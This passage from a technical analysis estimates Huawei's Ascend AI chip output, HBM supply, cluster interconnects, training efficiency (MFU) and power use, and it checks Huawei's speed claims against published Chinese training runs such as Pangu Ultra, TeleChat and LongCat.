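Huawei can design a chip faster than CXMT can build and debug a production line. Launching the 960DT earlier therefore means Huawei needs the memory sooner, but it doesn't make Chinese suppliers ready sooner. This fits the report that the 960DT will depend on Korean HBM. After the announcement, Somala and Bye still expected Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in chip performance and total production through 2030.

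### Other Chinese designers

Huawei shares the supply of Chinese HBM with other buyers, as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are all increasing production of their own accelerators. Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips* says Cambricon and Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, were testing CXMT's HBM3E in August and could use it in products in 2027. Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's memory therefore falls from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028.

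A change in that share affects Huawei's output much more than China's total, because memory that goes to Cambricon still ends up in a Chinese accelerator. If other designers get as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, their share of the memory would add nearly 0.5 million H100e to Huawei's 1 million in 2028.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's share of domestic AI computing production in 2026 at about 80 per cent. Dividing Huawei's 880,000 H100e by 0.8 gives roughly 1.1 million H100e for all Chinese designers, of which about 220,000 come from companies other than Huawei. This total already includes Cambricon and Alibaba, so adding separate figures for them would count their output twice.

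Prices also show how scarce the memory is. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent, and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised theirs by similar amounts. At the Shenzhen broker's price, the four memory stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, more than two-fifths of the card's price.

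The new price also weakens the argument that Ascend chips are good value. At $37,000 instead of the $20,000 Epoch AI had assumed, the 950DT no longer matches Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. The B300 offers almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar and about six times as much FP4 arithmetic.

### How Huawei can lead the Chinese market with so few chips

Jensen Huang said in an interview quoted in AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the export controls. By September 2026, Eric Xu of Huawei was saying that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia there. Xu admitted that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect, but the claim is plausible. He also said that Huawei did not have enough production capacity to meet demand even within China.

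Both statements can be true because market share measures what companies sell, not what customers want to buy. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China come to about 89,000 H100e. If Huawei sells all of its 880,000 H100e and other Chinese designers sell 220,000, the market is about 1.2 million H100e and Huawei has 74 per cent of it. Huawei's share would be the same if every company sold a tenth as much.

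The calculation leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, most of which comes from Nvidia chips counted in another country's sales. Adding the 120,000 to 480,000 H100e that may have been smuggled into China in 2026 reduces Huawei's share to between 53 and 67 per cent. A high market share for Huawei is good evidence that Nvidia has lost lawful sales in China, but not that Chinese developers have enough computing power.

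## Working out the training speed of an Ascend cluster

Huawei will likely produce 600,000 to 900,000 H100e in 2026. That figure adds up the chips' peak arithmetic rates, which chips in a large cluster never reach. A standard formula estimates training time from the number of chips, but the result depends heavily on how long the analyst assumes the chips wait for data.

### What happens in a training step

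Developers usually run several copies of a model at once, each on its own group of chips. Every training step has three stages:

1. Each group runs a different batch of text through its copy, predicts the next tokens and measures the errors.
2. The chips work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change.
3. The groups exchange their results and average them, so that every copy makes the same adjustment.

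A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers also split up each copy. They can place different layers on different chips, which pass their results along a chain, or divide the calculations within a layer, which requires the chips to exchange partial results at every layer. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* says that chains and averaging create modest traffic between servers, while divided layers create frequent, time-sensitive traffic. Many developers therefore divide a layer only among the chips of a single server.

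Good software runs some of these exchanges at the same time as other calculations, but the chips sit idle during the rest. If a step takes 10 seconds and the chips are idle for 4 of them, doubling their arithmetic speed halves only the other 6, so the step still takes 7 seconds.

### The training-time formula

Training time in seconds = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (chips × peak rate × MFU)

- **Parameters** are the numbers that training adjusts.
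- **Tokens** are the pieces of text the model processes, counting repeats.
- **6** is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work backwards.
- **Peak rate** is one chip's dense rate, in operations per second, for the number format used.
- **MFU**, or model FLOPs utilisation, is the share of the cluster's peak rate that goes into these necessary calculations.

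Waiting, slow memory and poorly written software all lower MFU. Some programs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The repeated work keeps the chips busy but does not count towards MFU.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The run needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶-operation run used earlier. Assume 10,000 chips, 16-bit arithmetic, and peak rates of 989 teraFLOPS for the H100 and 800 for the 910C. At an assumed MFU of 40 per cent, the H100s take

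6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40) = 1.52 million seconds, or 17.6 days

At the same MFU, 10,000 910Cs take 21.7 days. In the next table, the H100's MFU stays at 40 per cent and the 910C's is lower.

| Assumed MFU of the 910C | Days with 10,000 910Cs | 910Cs needed to replace one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.7 | 1.24 |
| 35% | 24.8 | 1.41 |
| 30% | 28.9 | 1.65 |
| 20% | 43.4 | 2.47 |

The last column doesn't depend on the size of the model or the amount of text. At 30 per cent, it is (989 × 0.40) ÷ (800 × 0.30) = 1.65, so the developer would need 16,500 910Cs to match 10,000 H100s.

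That number is slightly too low, because a larger cluster usually has a lower MFU. If the extra 6,500 chips reduce the MFU from 30 to 28 per cent, matching the H100s takes about 17,700 chips.

For FP8 training, the newer 950DT has a peak speed of 919 teraFLOPS per chip in Huawei's 64-chip cabinet. At that speed, replacing one H100 takes 2.2 chips if both run at the same model FLOPs utilization (MFU), or 2.9 if the Ascend gets 30 per cent and the H100 gets 40 per cent.

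Two mistakes are common with this formula:

- **Mixing peak rates.** A developer who divides by the H100's advertised rate, which assumes sparsity, gets half the MFU of one who divides by the dense rate. The analyst has to use the same peak rate as the source of the MFU.
- **Counting unused parameters.** Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion but uses 37 billion at a time, so putting the larger number in the formula makes the training time 18 times too long.

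### Joining more chips at high speed

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, admitted in 2025 that a single Huawei chip "still lags behind Nvidia's", according to China Daily. Huawei tries to make up for this by connecting more chips with fast links.

A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by the fastest links. In an H100 server, the domain has eight chips. Each chip can send 450 GB/s to the others, half of the 900 GB/s that Nvidia advertises, which counts both directions. Traffic between servers uses a much slower network. DeepSeek, for example, linked its H800 servers at 400 gigabits a second, or 50 GB/s. On the same network, an H100 would send data to another server at a ninth of the speed it gets inside its own.

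Nvidia's NVL72 extends the domain to a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each chip can send 900 GB/s, and Epoch AI says all 72 can do so at once. Outside the rack, the speed drops to 100 GB/s.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, 12 for the chips and 4 for network switches. The network has enough capacity for every chip to send data at full speed at once. The CloudMatrix384 paper reports that bandwidth is less than 3 per cent lower between servers than within one.

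| System | Accelerators in the domain | Speed per chip, one way (GB/s) | Full speed for all chips at once | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 450 | yes | 8 |
| NVL72 with B300s | 72 | 900 | yes | about 165 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 400 | yes | about 300 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | up to 8,192 | about 1,000 | no | about 3,800 |

CloudMatrix therefore has nearly twice the 16-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's rack, but uses more than five times as many chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei has deployed over 1,000 of its 910C systems. If each had all 384 chips, together they would hold at least 384,000 accelerators, though these would be spread among many owners. In September 2025, when Huawei had deployed 300 systems, Xu said they served more than 20 customers, which works out to an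 average of at most 15 systems, or fewer than 6,000 chips, per customer.

### How the Atlas 950 SuperPoD differs

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD holds up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets. According to Epoch AI, Huawei can't connect all of those chips to one another at full speed, so it arranges them in levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the full system. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct connections, but data for a distant chip has to pass through links shared with many other chips.

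The 1,000 GB/s in the table is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. For example, if the links between groups can carry only a quarter of what the chips can send, each chip gets 250 GB/s when every chip sends data to another group at the same time.

Calculating the real effect requires the pairwise bandwidth (the speed between two given chips) and the bisection bandwidth (the total speed between the two halves of the system), but Huawei has not published either figure.

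Much of the traffic in training is local, so this design can save money by making short connections fast and long ones slower. *UB-Mesh* (2025), the technical paper on the design, reports about the same training performance as a conventional switched network at roughly twice the cost efficiency. It also reports more than 95 per cent linearity on several training tasks, meaning that speed grew almost in proportion to the number of chips. These results are encouraging for workloads that keep their traffic local, but they don't establish how a full SuperPoD performs on others.

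It's also unclear whether any customer has a system with 8,192 chips. TechNode reports that Ascend 950 systems have entered commercial use but doesn't give their size. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives a maximum of 1,024 chips for the previous generation and 4,096 for the new Ascend 960 system. The smaller number matches one group in the Atlas 950 design, so Huawei may have delivered only single groups so far. Until a customer reports a larger system, 8,192 chips is best treated as a design limit.

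### Why mixture-of-experts models suit large domains

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each of these layers and uses eight per token. The developer can place the experts on different chips, but then each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back at every such layer.

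If the 256 experts are on 256 chips in eight-chip servers, and tokens are assigned to experts at random, only 3 per cent of the assignments stay within the token's own server and the other 97 per cent cross the slower network. Developers can reduce this traffic by restricting which experts a token may use. In a CloudMatrix 384, all 256 chips are in the same domain, so the restriction is unnecessary.

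Spreading out the experts also helps weaker chips by giving each one less to store and calculate. Epoch AI says the messages are numerous but tiny, so the speed of a single link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive them. The best evidence for this approach comes from running models for users, for which the CloudMatrix384 paper describes putting one expert on each processor die. Link speed may matter more in training, which handles far more tokens at a time.

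### Checking Huawei's speed claims

Huawei says larger domains greatly increase MFU. Communication takes more than 40 per cent of training time in a 100,000-chip cluster of ordinary servers, according to *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a company announcement republished by the Chinese business site 财经网. In a Huawei simulation, MFU was 2.75 times as high when the cluster was built from systems of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers. But 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, reports that another Huawei executive gave an increase from 20 to 35 per cent, or only 1.75 times.

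If communication takes 40 per cent of the time, removing all of it makes training 1.67 times as fast. Speeding training up to 1.75 times its original rate would require communication to take at least 43 per cent of the time, which fits "more than 40". Reaching 2.75 times would require at least 64 per cent. The lower figure is easier to believe, but it still assumes the new network removes nearly all the waiting. Someone may have confused a rise *to* 1.75 times with a rise *by* 1.75 times, or the two figures may describe different systems.

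Xu expected the Atlas 950 SuperPoD to have 17 times the training performance of the 384-chip system, but it has 21 times as many chips. Each 950DT would therefore train at about 80 per cent of the speed of a 910C, although its advertised 8-bit rate is 28 per cent higher than the 910C's 16-bit rate. Xu also forecast 4.91 million training tokens a second, but this can't be converted into an MFU without the size of the model.

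### Electricity

Blablová and Rahman list 700 watts for both the H100 and the 910C. At 40 per cent MFU for the H100 and 30 per cent for the 910C, the 910C therefore uses 1.65 times as much electricity for the same work. The example run uses about 2.9 gigawatt-hours on H100s and 4.9 on 910Cs, counting only the accelerators.

At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $150,000. The extra 6,500 chips cost $130 million at an assumed $20,000 each, and if they last five years, a 17.6-day run's share of that is about $1.25 million. Electricity is a small part of the added cost of using weaker chips, and a developer with plenty of money and cheap power could accept that cost.

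Even if electricity were free, the developer would still need 6,500 more accelerators, each with scarce high-bandwidth memory. The site would also need a grid connection and cooling for 11.6 megawatts of accelerators instead of 7.

Whole systems use considerably more power than the chips alone. At about 100 kilowatts per cabinet, the 128 computing cabinets of a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would draw 12.8 megawatts, or 3.4 kilowatts per H100e, not counting the 32 cabinets of network equipment. If a complete H100 system used 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, twice the chip's own power, the SuperPoD would need 2.4 times as much electricity for the same peak arithmetic.

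### Optical links, failures and restarts

Some of that power goes into the modules that convert electrical signals to light for optical fibre links. Larger systems need these links because, Xu said, copper cables can connect two cabinets at most. The modules have been less reliable than copper, but Huawei says it has made optical links 100 times more reliable in its latest systems, partly by detecting a fault and switching to another path within about 100 nanoseconds.

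*Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), newswit's copy of a Huawei press release, says the 4,096 accelerators in the next-generation Atlas 960E SuperPoD would normally need 48,000 optical modules, or almost 12 each. Huawei replaces them with 5,500 larger units placed close to the chips and expects to save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per accelerator. That is about a fifth of what a 910C uses. The Ascend 960 systems are due in 2027, so the saving doesn't apply to clusters running now.

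A failed chip or link can stop an entire training run, because the other chips need the results it produces or carries. Developers therefore regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. After a failure, they replace or bypass the faulty part, reload the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. Huawei acknowledges that larger clusters are interrupted more often.

Suppose each accelerator, with its share of the network, interrupts training once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A cluster of 10,000 H100s then stops every 5 hours, and a cluster of 16,500 910Cs stops every 3 hours. If each stop wastes half an hour, the H100 cluster loses 10 per cent of its time and the 910C cluster more than 16 per cent. MFU figures usually leave out this lost time. Including it raises the number of 910Cs needed per H100 from 1.65 to almost 1.8. This assumes both chips fail at the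 same rate, so the number would be higher if the 910C is less reliable.

Huawei's claim of 99.8 per cent availability for the 960E is not enough to work out how much training time a cluster would lose to failures. A 100,000-chip cluster would need about 25 of these systems. If they failed independently and training needed all of them, they would all be working at once only about 95 per cent of the time. Availability also doesn't count work that has to be repeated after a failure. A two-minute outage can set training back by half an hour if the last checkpoint is old.

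### What CUDA and CANN do

Researchers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, which lets them describe calculations without writing instructions for a particular chip. On Nvidia hardware, CUDA provides the tools that turn those descriptions into programs the chip can run, along with libraries of ready-made operations. CANN does the same for Ascend. Its driver controls the chip, its runtime schedules work and manages memory, and its libraries supply common operations and communication between chips. Its graph engine analyzes the whole calculation and combines operations where possible.

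Moving existing work to Ascend may be "almost friction-free", as the CloudMatrix384 paper calls it, for a model built entirely from standard operations. But developers of large models often write their own operations for Nvidia chips to save time or memory, and they have to rewrite and tune these for Ascend. They also have to check that the results still match, because a small numerical error can ruin a long run. When a run crashes, they have to find out whether the cause is their own code, CANN or the hardware.

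Blablová and Rahman describe developers' complaints about frequent crashes and poor documentation. They also report that Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their training code to Ascend, which suggests that porting it is difficult.

The same chips can run at very different speeds depending on the software. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. The test didn't involve training, but it shows why a chip's specifications alone can't predict its speed.

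### Open-source code and the 950's programming model

In August 2025, Huawei promised to open-source most of CANN by the end of the year, but to open only the interfaces of the compiler, which translates programs into the chip's instructions. Developers can now fix many problems themselves instead of waiting for Huawei. By September 2026, according to 财经网, outsiders made up 61 per cent of CANN's developers, more than 5,200 people were active each month, and users could install Ascend support directly from PyTorch's website. This is good evidence of interest in CANN, but it doesn't measure the software's speed or reliability.

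The Ascend 950 also changes how programmers use the chip. Earlier models relied on SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction acts on a whole block of numbers. This uses silicon efficiently but is awkward when the data are scattered or need different treatment. The 950 adds SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which many small threads each handle their own data. CUDA uses this model, so Nvidia programmers will find it familiar. The 950 can also read memory in 128-byte pieces. Older chips read 512 bytes at a time, so to fetch a single 128-byte item they had to read four times as much data as they needed.

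A CUDA program still won't run on the 950 unchanged. Developers have to translate it and tune it for a chip with different memory and arithmetic units. The 910C lacks the 950's new hardware, so a company that owns both chips may have to maintain two versions of its fastest code.

### Whether scarcity will speed up improvement

Epoch AI suggests that the chip shortage could help CANN catch up. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia hardware have a strong reason to make Ascend work well. Their large training runs would expose faults, Huawei would fix them and adjust its next chips, and the better system would attract more developers. According to an AI-generated digest of Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025), Xu made a similar argument that year, comparing software habits to loyalty to Apple's iPhone system and suggesting that engineers would eventually switch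 if they couldn't get Nvidia chips.

Raising the MFU of existing 910Cs from 20 to 30 per cent would speed up training as much as adding 50 per cent more chips, without using any more memory or wafers. Chinese developers often publish their methods, so improvements could also spread quickly.

Improving CANN depends on developers doing difficult training work on Ascend, but Epoch AI finds that they still choose Nvidia when they can. Renting B200s abroad meets a developer's immediate need for compute but doesn't improve CANN. The November 2026 rule on remote access could therefore help Huawei's software if it pushes more training back to China, although developers would lose time moving their code.

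## Checking the estimate against real training runs

The estimate that 1.65 Ascend 910Cs replace one H100 assumes an MFU of 30 per cent for Huawei's chip and 40 per cent for Nvidia's. Since 2025, Huawei and several of its users have published results from real training runs that can be used to test the 30 per cent figure. They have an interest in making Chinese chips look good, but they give enough detail to check much of the arithmetic.

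### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei's Pangu team described a large run in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). The model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. The team trained it from scratch on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips with 64 GB of memory each, which fits the 910B. By the standard formula, the run needed

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion = 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations

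or about a ninth of the 10²⁶-operation run used as an example earlier. The team reports an MFU of just over 52 per cent. If each chip had a peak of 313 teraFLOPS, the figure for one version of the 910B, the run would have taken about 93 days without interruptions. Across all versions of the 910B, the range is 73 to 104 days.

Much of the engineering went into reducing idle time. The team divided the model's layers among eight groups of chips arranged in a chain. At the start of each step, the last group is idle until the first results reach it. The backward calculations run from the last group to the first, so at the end of the step the last group finishes while the first is still running. With 16 small batches passing through the chain, this waiting takes up 30 per cent of the time (7/23). The team then gave each group six separate slices of the model instead of one continuous block, so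 that work reached every group sooner. That cut the waiting to 6.8 per cent (7/103) and brought the MFU to about 43 per cent.

Merging operations accounted for most of the remaining gain. For example, the chips began sending finished parts of a result while still calculating the rest. The rise from 43 to 52 per cent means training ran about 21 per cent faster. The paper calls it a 9 per cent relative improvement, but nine is the difference in percentage points.

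The team also reports no loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's measured error that can ruin a run) and credits changes to the model's design. This is good evidence that the arithmetic was stable, but it doesn't show how often chips or cables failed.

Huawei's second paper, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), covers a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, which is closer to what leading Chinese developers now build. The team first reached an MFU of 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 chips, and later 30.0 per cent on about 6,000. Total speed rose by a factor of 2.4, from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second, partly because the team used about 50 per cent more chips. Speed per chip rose by a factor of 1.6, from about 150 to 240 tokens a second, which is consistent with the increase in MFU.

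To reach 30 per cent, the team had to fit the model to the hardware. It simulated how about 10,000 model designs would run on the Ascend 910B and chose one with 61 layers and 256 experts per layer. It made the model's dimensions multiples of 256 because the chip multiplies matrices in blocks of 16 by 16. It also rewrote the exchange of data between experts so that most of the data moved within a server. Training would have been faster if the software had skipped the excess tokens when too many were routed to the same expert. At this model's size, that would have skipped about 8 per cent of tokens, so the team kept them all.

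A company that arrives with a finished model design and code written for Nvidia chips will start below 30 per cent. The 18.9 per cent that Huawei's own engineers first got is a better guide to its early months.

### Why a high MFU doesn't mean a fast chip

The technical guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an MFU above 40 per cent. Pangu Ultra reached 52 per cent, but MFU compares a chip only with its own peak. Even at 40 per cent, 8,192 H100s would complete Pangu Ultra's training in 38 days instead of 93.

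H100 runs can also have a low MFU. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on Turkish legal language models, reports about 20 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 per cent for one with 4 billion. At 20.5 per cent, an H100 performs about 203 trillion useful operations a second. The Ascend chips that trained Pangu Ultra each performed between 146 and 208 trillion, depending on the version. An H100 at about 20 per cent MFU was therefore doing about as much useful work as an Ascend chip at about 50 per cent.

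A slower chip can have a higher MFU because it spends a smaller share of each training step waiting. In the earlier example, the step takes 10 seconds and the chip waits for 4 of them, so it is busy 60 per cent of the time. A chip with half the arithmetic speed on the same network would calculate for 12 seconds and still wait for 4. It would be busy 75 per cent of the time, but the step would take 16 seconds.

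Developers also differ in how they count the necessary operations. A model compares each token in a text only with earlier tokens, so about half of all possible pairs matter. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for Ascend, counts only that half. If that half makes up a quarter of a model's necessary operations, a developer who counted all pairs would report an MFU about a quarter higher at the same speed.

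The same paper gives a peak of about 353 teraFLOPS per chip for a system built from 910Cs, less than half the 910C's 800 teraFLOPS. The "chip" here is probably one of the 910C's two dies, which Ascend software can treat as separate devices. A count of Ascend "chips" or "NPUs" (neural processing units, Huawei's name for its accelerators) may therefore be twice the number of finished 910Cs.

### Later runs on Chinese chips

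China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, has trained several generations of models on Ascend. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes models of up to a trillion parameters. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes the next generation, which includes a 29-billion-parameter model that the company says it trained entirely on Ascend and a 285-billion-parameter model that it pretrained on 8,192 910Cs. The company released the larger model's weights in November, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026).

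The Xing 4 team timed the larger model on 1,024 NPUs, training on texts of 262,144 tokens. The team first replaced the chain of chip groups with a layout that keeps frequent traffic inside Huawei's large scale-up domains and sends only occasional updates between them. This cut each training step from 36.4 seconds to 31.8. Two further changes cut it to 24.5 seconds, about 1.5 times the original speed.

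The standard formula for MFU badly underestimates it here, because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is very large for texts this long. In a profile of one layer, three operations of that kind took 73 of 115 milliseconds. Each training step processes 16 texts, or 4.2 million tokens, and the model uses 17 billion parameters per token. With these timings, the formula gives 17 teraFLOPS per NPU, or 5 per cent of the peak for one die.

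China Telecom's results also show that delays within servers slow training more in larger clusters. The ordinary processors in each server prepare data and hand out work, and background programs can delay them. Reserving some of their cores for training raised speed by 1–2 per cent on 512 accelerators but by 5–10 per cent on 8,192, presumably because a larger cluster is more likely to include a delayed server that the others must wait for.

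The best MFU figure for the 910C comes from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a Shenzhen Loop Area Institute paper on further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The institute's engineers got an MFU of 11.67 per cent with publicly available settings, then raised it to 34.22 per cent by reorganising how they split the model and rewriting slow operations. To replace one H100 running at 40 per cent MFU, a developer would need 4.2 910Cs at the lower figure or 1.45 at the higher one.

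Before the changes, communication took 52 per cent of the chips' measured working time. Traffic between experts took less than 8 per cent, which supports Huawei's argument that large domains suit these models. But combining partial results took 25 per cent and passing data along the chain took 19 per cent, so the fast network alone did not remove the waiting. DeepSeek's method of reading long texts also caused difficulty because it gathers scattered pieces of data, which Ascend's block-based design does slowly.

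This was probably the run that the Shenzhen government announced in June, which used a cluster of about 1,000 chips (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The run shows that 910Cs can hold and adjust every parameter of a very large model. But DeepSeek had already done the pretraining, and the cluster was about an eighth the size of China Telecom's.

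| Run | Model | Chips | First MFU | Best MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | dense, 135 billion parameters | 8,192, probably 910Bs | 43% | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | mixture of experts, 718 billion | about 4,000, then 6,000 | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| SLAI T-Rex | mixture of experts, 1.6 trillion | about 1,000 910Cs | 11.7% | 34.2% |

For mixture-of-experts models, an MFU of 30 per cent is therefore a reasonable assumption after months of expert tuning, but 10 to 20 per cent is more realistic for a developer's first attempt.

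### Meituan's 50,000 accelerators

The largest announced run on Chinese hardware is from Meituan, a food-delivery and internet company. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, examines Meituan's statement that it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The training therefore took about 10²⁵ operations, almost the same as Pangu Ultra.

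At 313 teraFLOPS per chip and 30 per cent MFU, 50,000 chips would need about 25 days. Cunningham assumes that failures and restarts took 25 to 60 per cent of the time, which raises the total to 33 to 62 days, and uses 33 days as the base case. The estimate shows that Meituan's account is possible, but it is not a second measurement of how well Ascend chips perform, because the 30 per cent comes from Huawei's Pangu paper. Meituan hasn't disclosed the duration, the MFU or the number of failures, though it says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model.

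Meituan did not name the chip but said each accelerator had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham concludes that this rules out the 910C, which has 128 GB, and suggests the 910B was used. But if Meituan counted each die as an accelerator, the 910C would fit, because each of its two dies has 64 GB. Meituan also connected its machines in groups of up to 48. With eight 910Cs in each machine, a group would have 384, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. The run may have used about 25,000 910Cs rather than 50,000 910Bs. The estimated duration would hardly change, because one 910C die is about as fast as a 910B.

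Huawei has separately said it cut daily training failures by 70 per cent. Without the starting number, this could mean a drop from 10 failures a day to 3 or from 100 to 30.

### DeepSeek's failed attempt and later plans

DeepSeek's experience is the most important evidence against relying on these results. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to switch to Ascend after it released its R1 model that January. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), which quotes the newspaper, three people said DeepSeek ran into "persistent technical issues" while training its next model, R2. The company then used Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running models. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that the team could not complete a successful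 training run even with Huawei engineers on site.

The sources are anonymous, but the account fits complaints about crashes and poor documentation from other Ascend users that summer. It is also consistent with Huawei's success a few months earlier, because Huawei designed Pangu for its own chips and could ask the people who built them for help. DeepSeek had developed its methods on Nvidia hardware, including training at FP8, which the 910B and 910C do not support. The Pangu results show what Ascend could do when used by the most expert team, but a very capable outside team could still fail with it, as DeepSeek did with R2.

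DeepSeek's V4 is harder to classify. When the company released a preview in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Ascend, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done some of the training on Ascend chips. Neither specified which stage of training. Cunningham also cites a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators.

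In theory, that many 950DTs could complete 10²⁵ operations in about a month at 30 per cent MFU, so the number of chips alone doesn't rule out pretraining. But V4 is unlikely to have been pretrained on them, because Huawei began mass-producing the first version of the 950 only in early 2026. Cunningham concludes that the fleet could serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its later training, but that nothing establishes that V4 was pretrained on Huawei hardware.

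DeepSeek's next model, V5, may provide a clearer test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a November report in a Chinese newspaper, which was based on several industry sources. This is still only a plan, and DeepSeek had also planned to train R2 on Ascend.

### Which Chinese models used Chinese chips

The stage matters because pretraining, post-training and serving place different demands on a cluster. Pretraining trains a new model on trillions of tokens and keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks. Post-training adjusts the pretrained model and usually needs far less computing. Serving can run on many separate machines. The table lists the main public claims.

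| Model | Work done on Chinese chips | Hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | pretraining and later training | Ascend, probably 910B | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | all training stages | Ascend | Huawei |
| Xing 4, 29 billion | all training | Ascend | China Telecom |
| Xing 4, 285 billion | pretraining | Ascend 910C | China Telecom |
| LongCat 2.0 | pretraining | not named | Meituan, cited by Cunningham |
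| Intern Lumina U2 | training and serving | Ascend | developers' paper |
| DeepSeek-V4 | some training, stage unclear; serving | Ascend | Cunningham |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Shenzhen version | later training only | Ascend 910C | SLAI T-Rex |
| DeepSeek V5 | planned training | Ascend | TechNode |

*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that reads and generates images. When its developers moved their code to CANN, they could keep the CUDA commands because an added library redirects those commands to Ascend. But they had to rebuild the fast expert layers, which were written specifically for GPUs, and they found that memory was the tightest limit in training.

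Most developers of China's leading language models are missing from the table or appear only in part. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, Shen (2026) wrote in June that no top Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on domestic chips. Alibaba has trained its latest models on Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Cunningham says Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, still appears to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important runs. Huawei has helped iFlytek move its training code to Ascend, but that doesn't show that iFlytek has completed a model there. The Zhipu model in Shen's article is GLM-Image, an image generator, so it is weak evidence of how the company trains its main language models.

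Xing 4 and LongCat show that organisations other than Huawei can now complete large pretraining runs on Chinese hardware. LongCat scores below the leading models on tests, but the chips are only one possible reason. There are enough figures to calculate the training compute for Pangu Ultra and LongCat. Each used about a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example.

### Where the 60 per cent figure came from

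News reports often say that the 910C has 60 per cent of the H100's performance. The figure comes from an early 2025 comment by Yuchen Jin, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*. Jin wrote that "inference performance" (performance when running a trained model) reached 60 per cent of the H100's, "from developers [sic] experience". The comment omits the model, number format, batch size and software used, so nobody can repeat the test.

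Later articles presented the figure as more authoritative than that. Tom's Hardware first called Jin an industry figure, but its *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* refers to "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin". Qi, writing in The Standard, relied on an article by the WeChat account AGIHunt and attributed the result to DeepSeek's own research. Qi also wrote that the result applied to "reasoning tasks", which is probably a translation error, because the Chinese word *tuili* means both inference and reasoning.

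By April 2025, reports of the comparison no longer mentioned inference. TrendForce cited reports that the 910C offered up to 320 teraFLOPS at FP16 and 60 to 70 per cent of the H100's performance. These numbers contradict each other, because 320 is only 32 per cent of the H100's 989. The reports may have combined a figure for one of the 910C's two dies with a percentage for the whole chip, since two dies at 320 teraFLOPS each would provide 640, or 65 per cent of the H100's rate.

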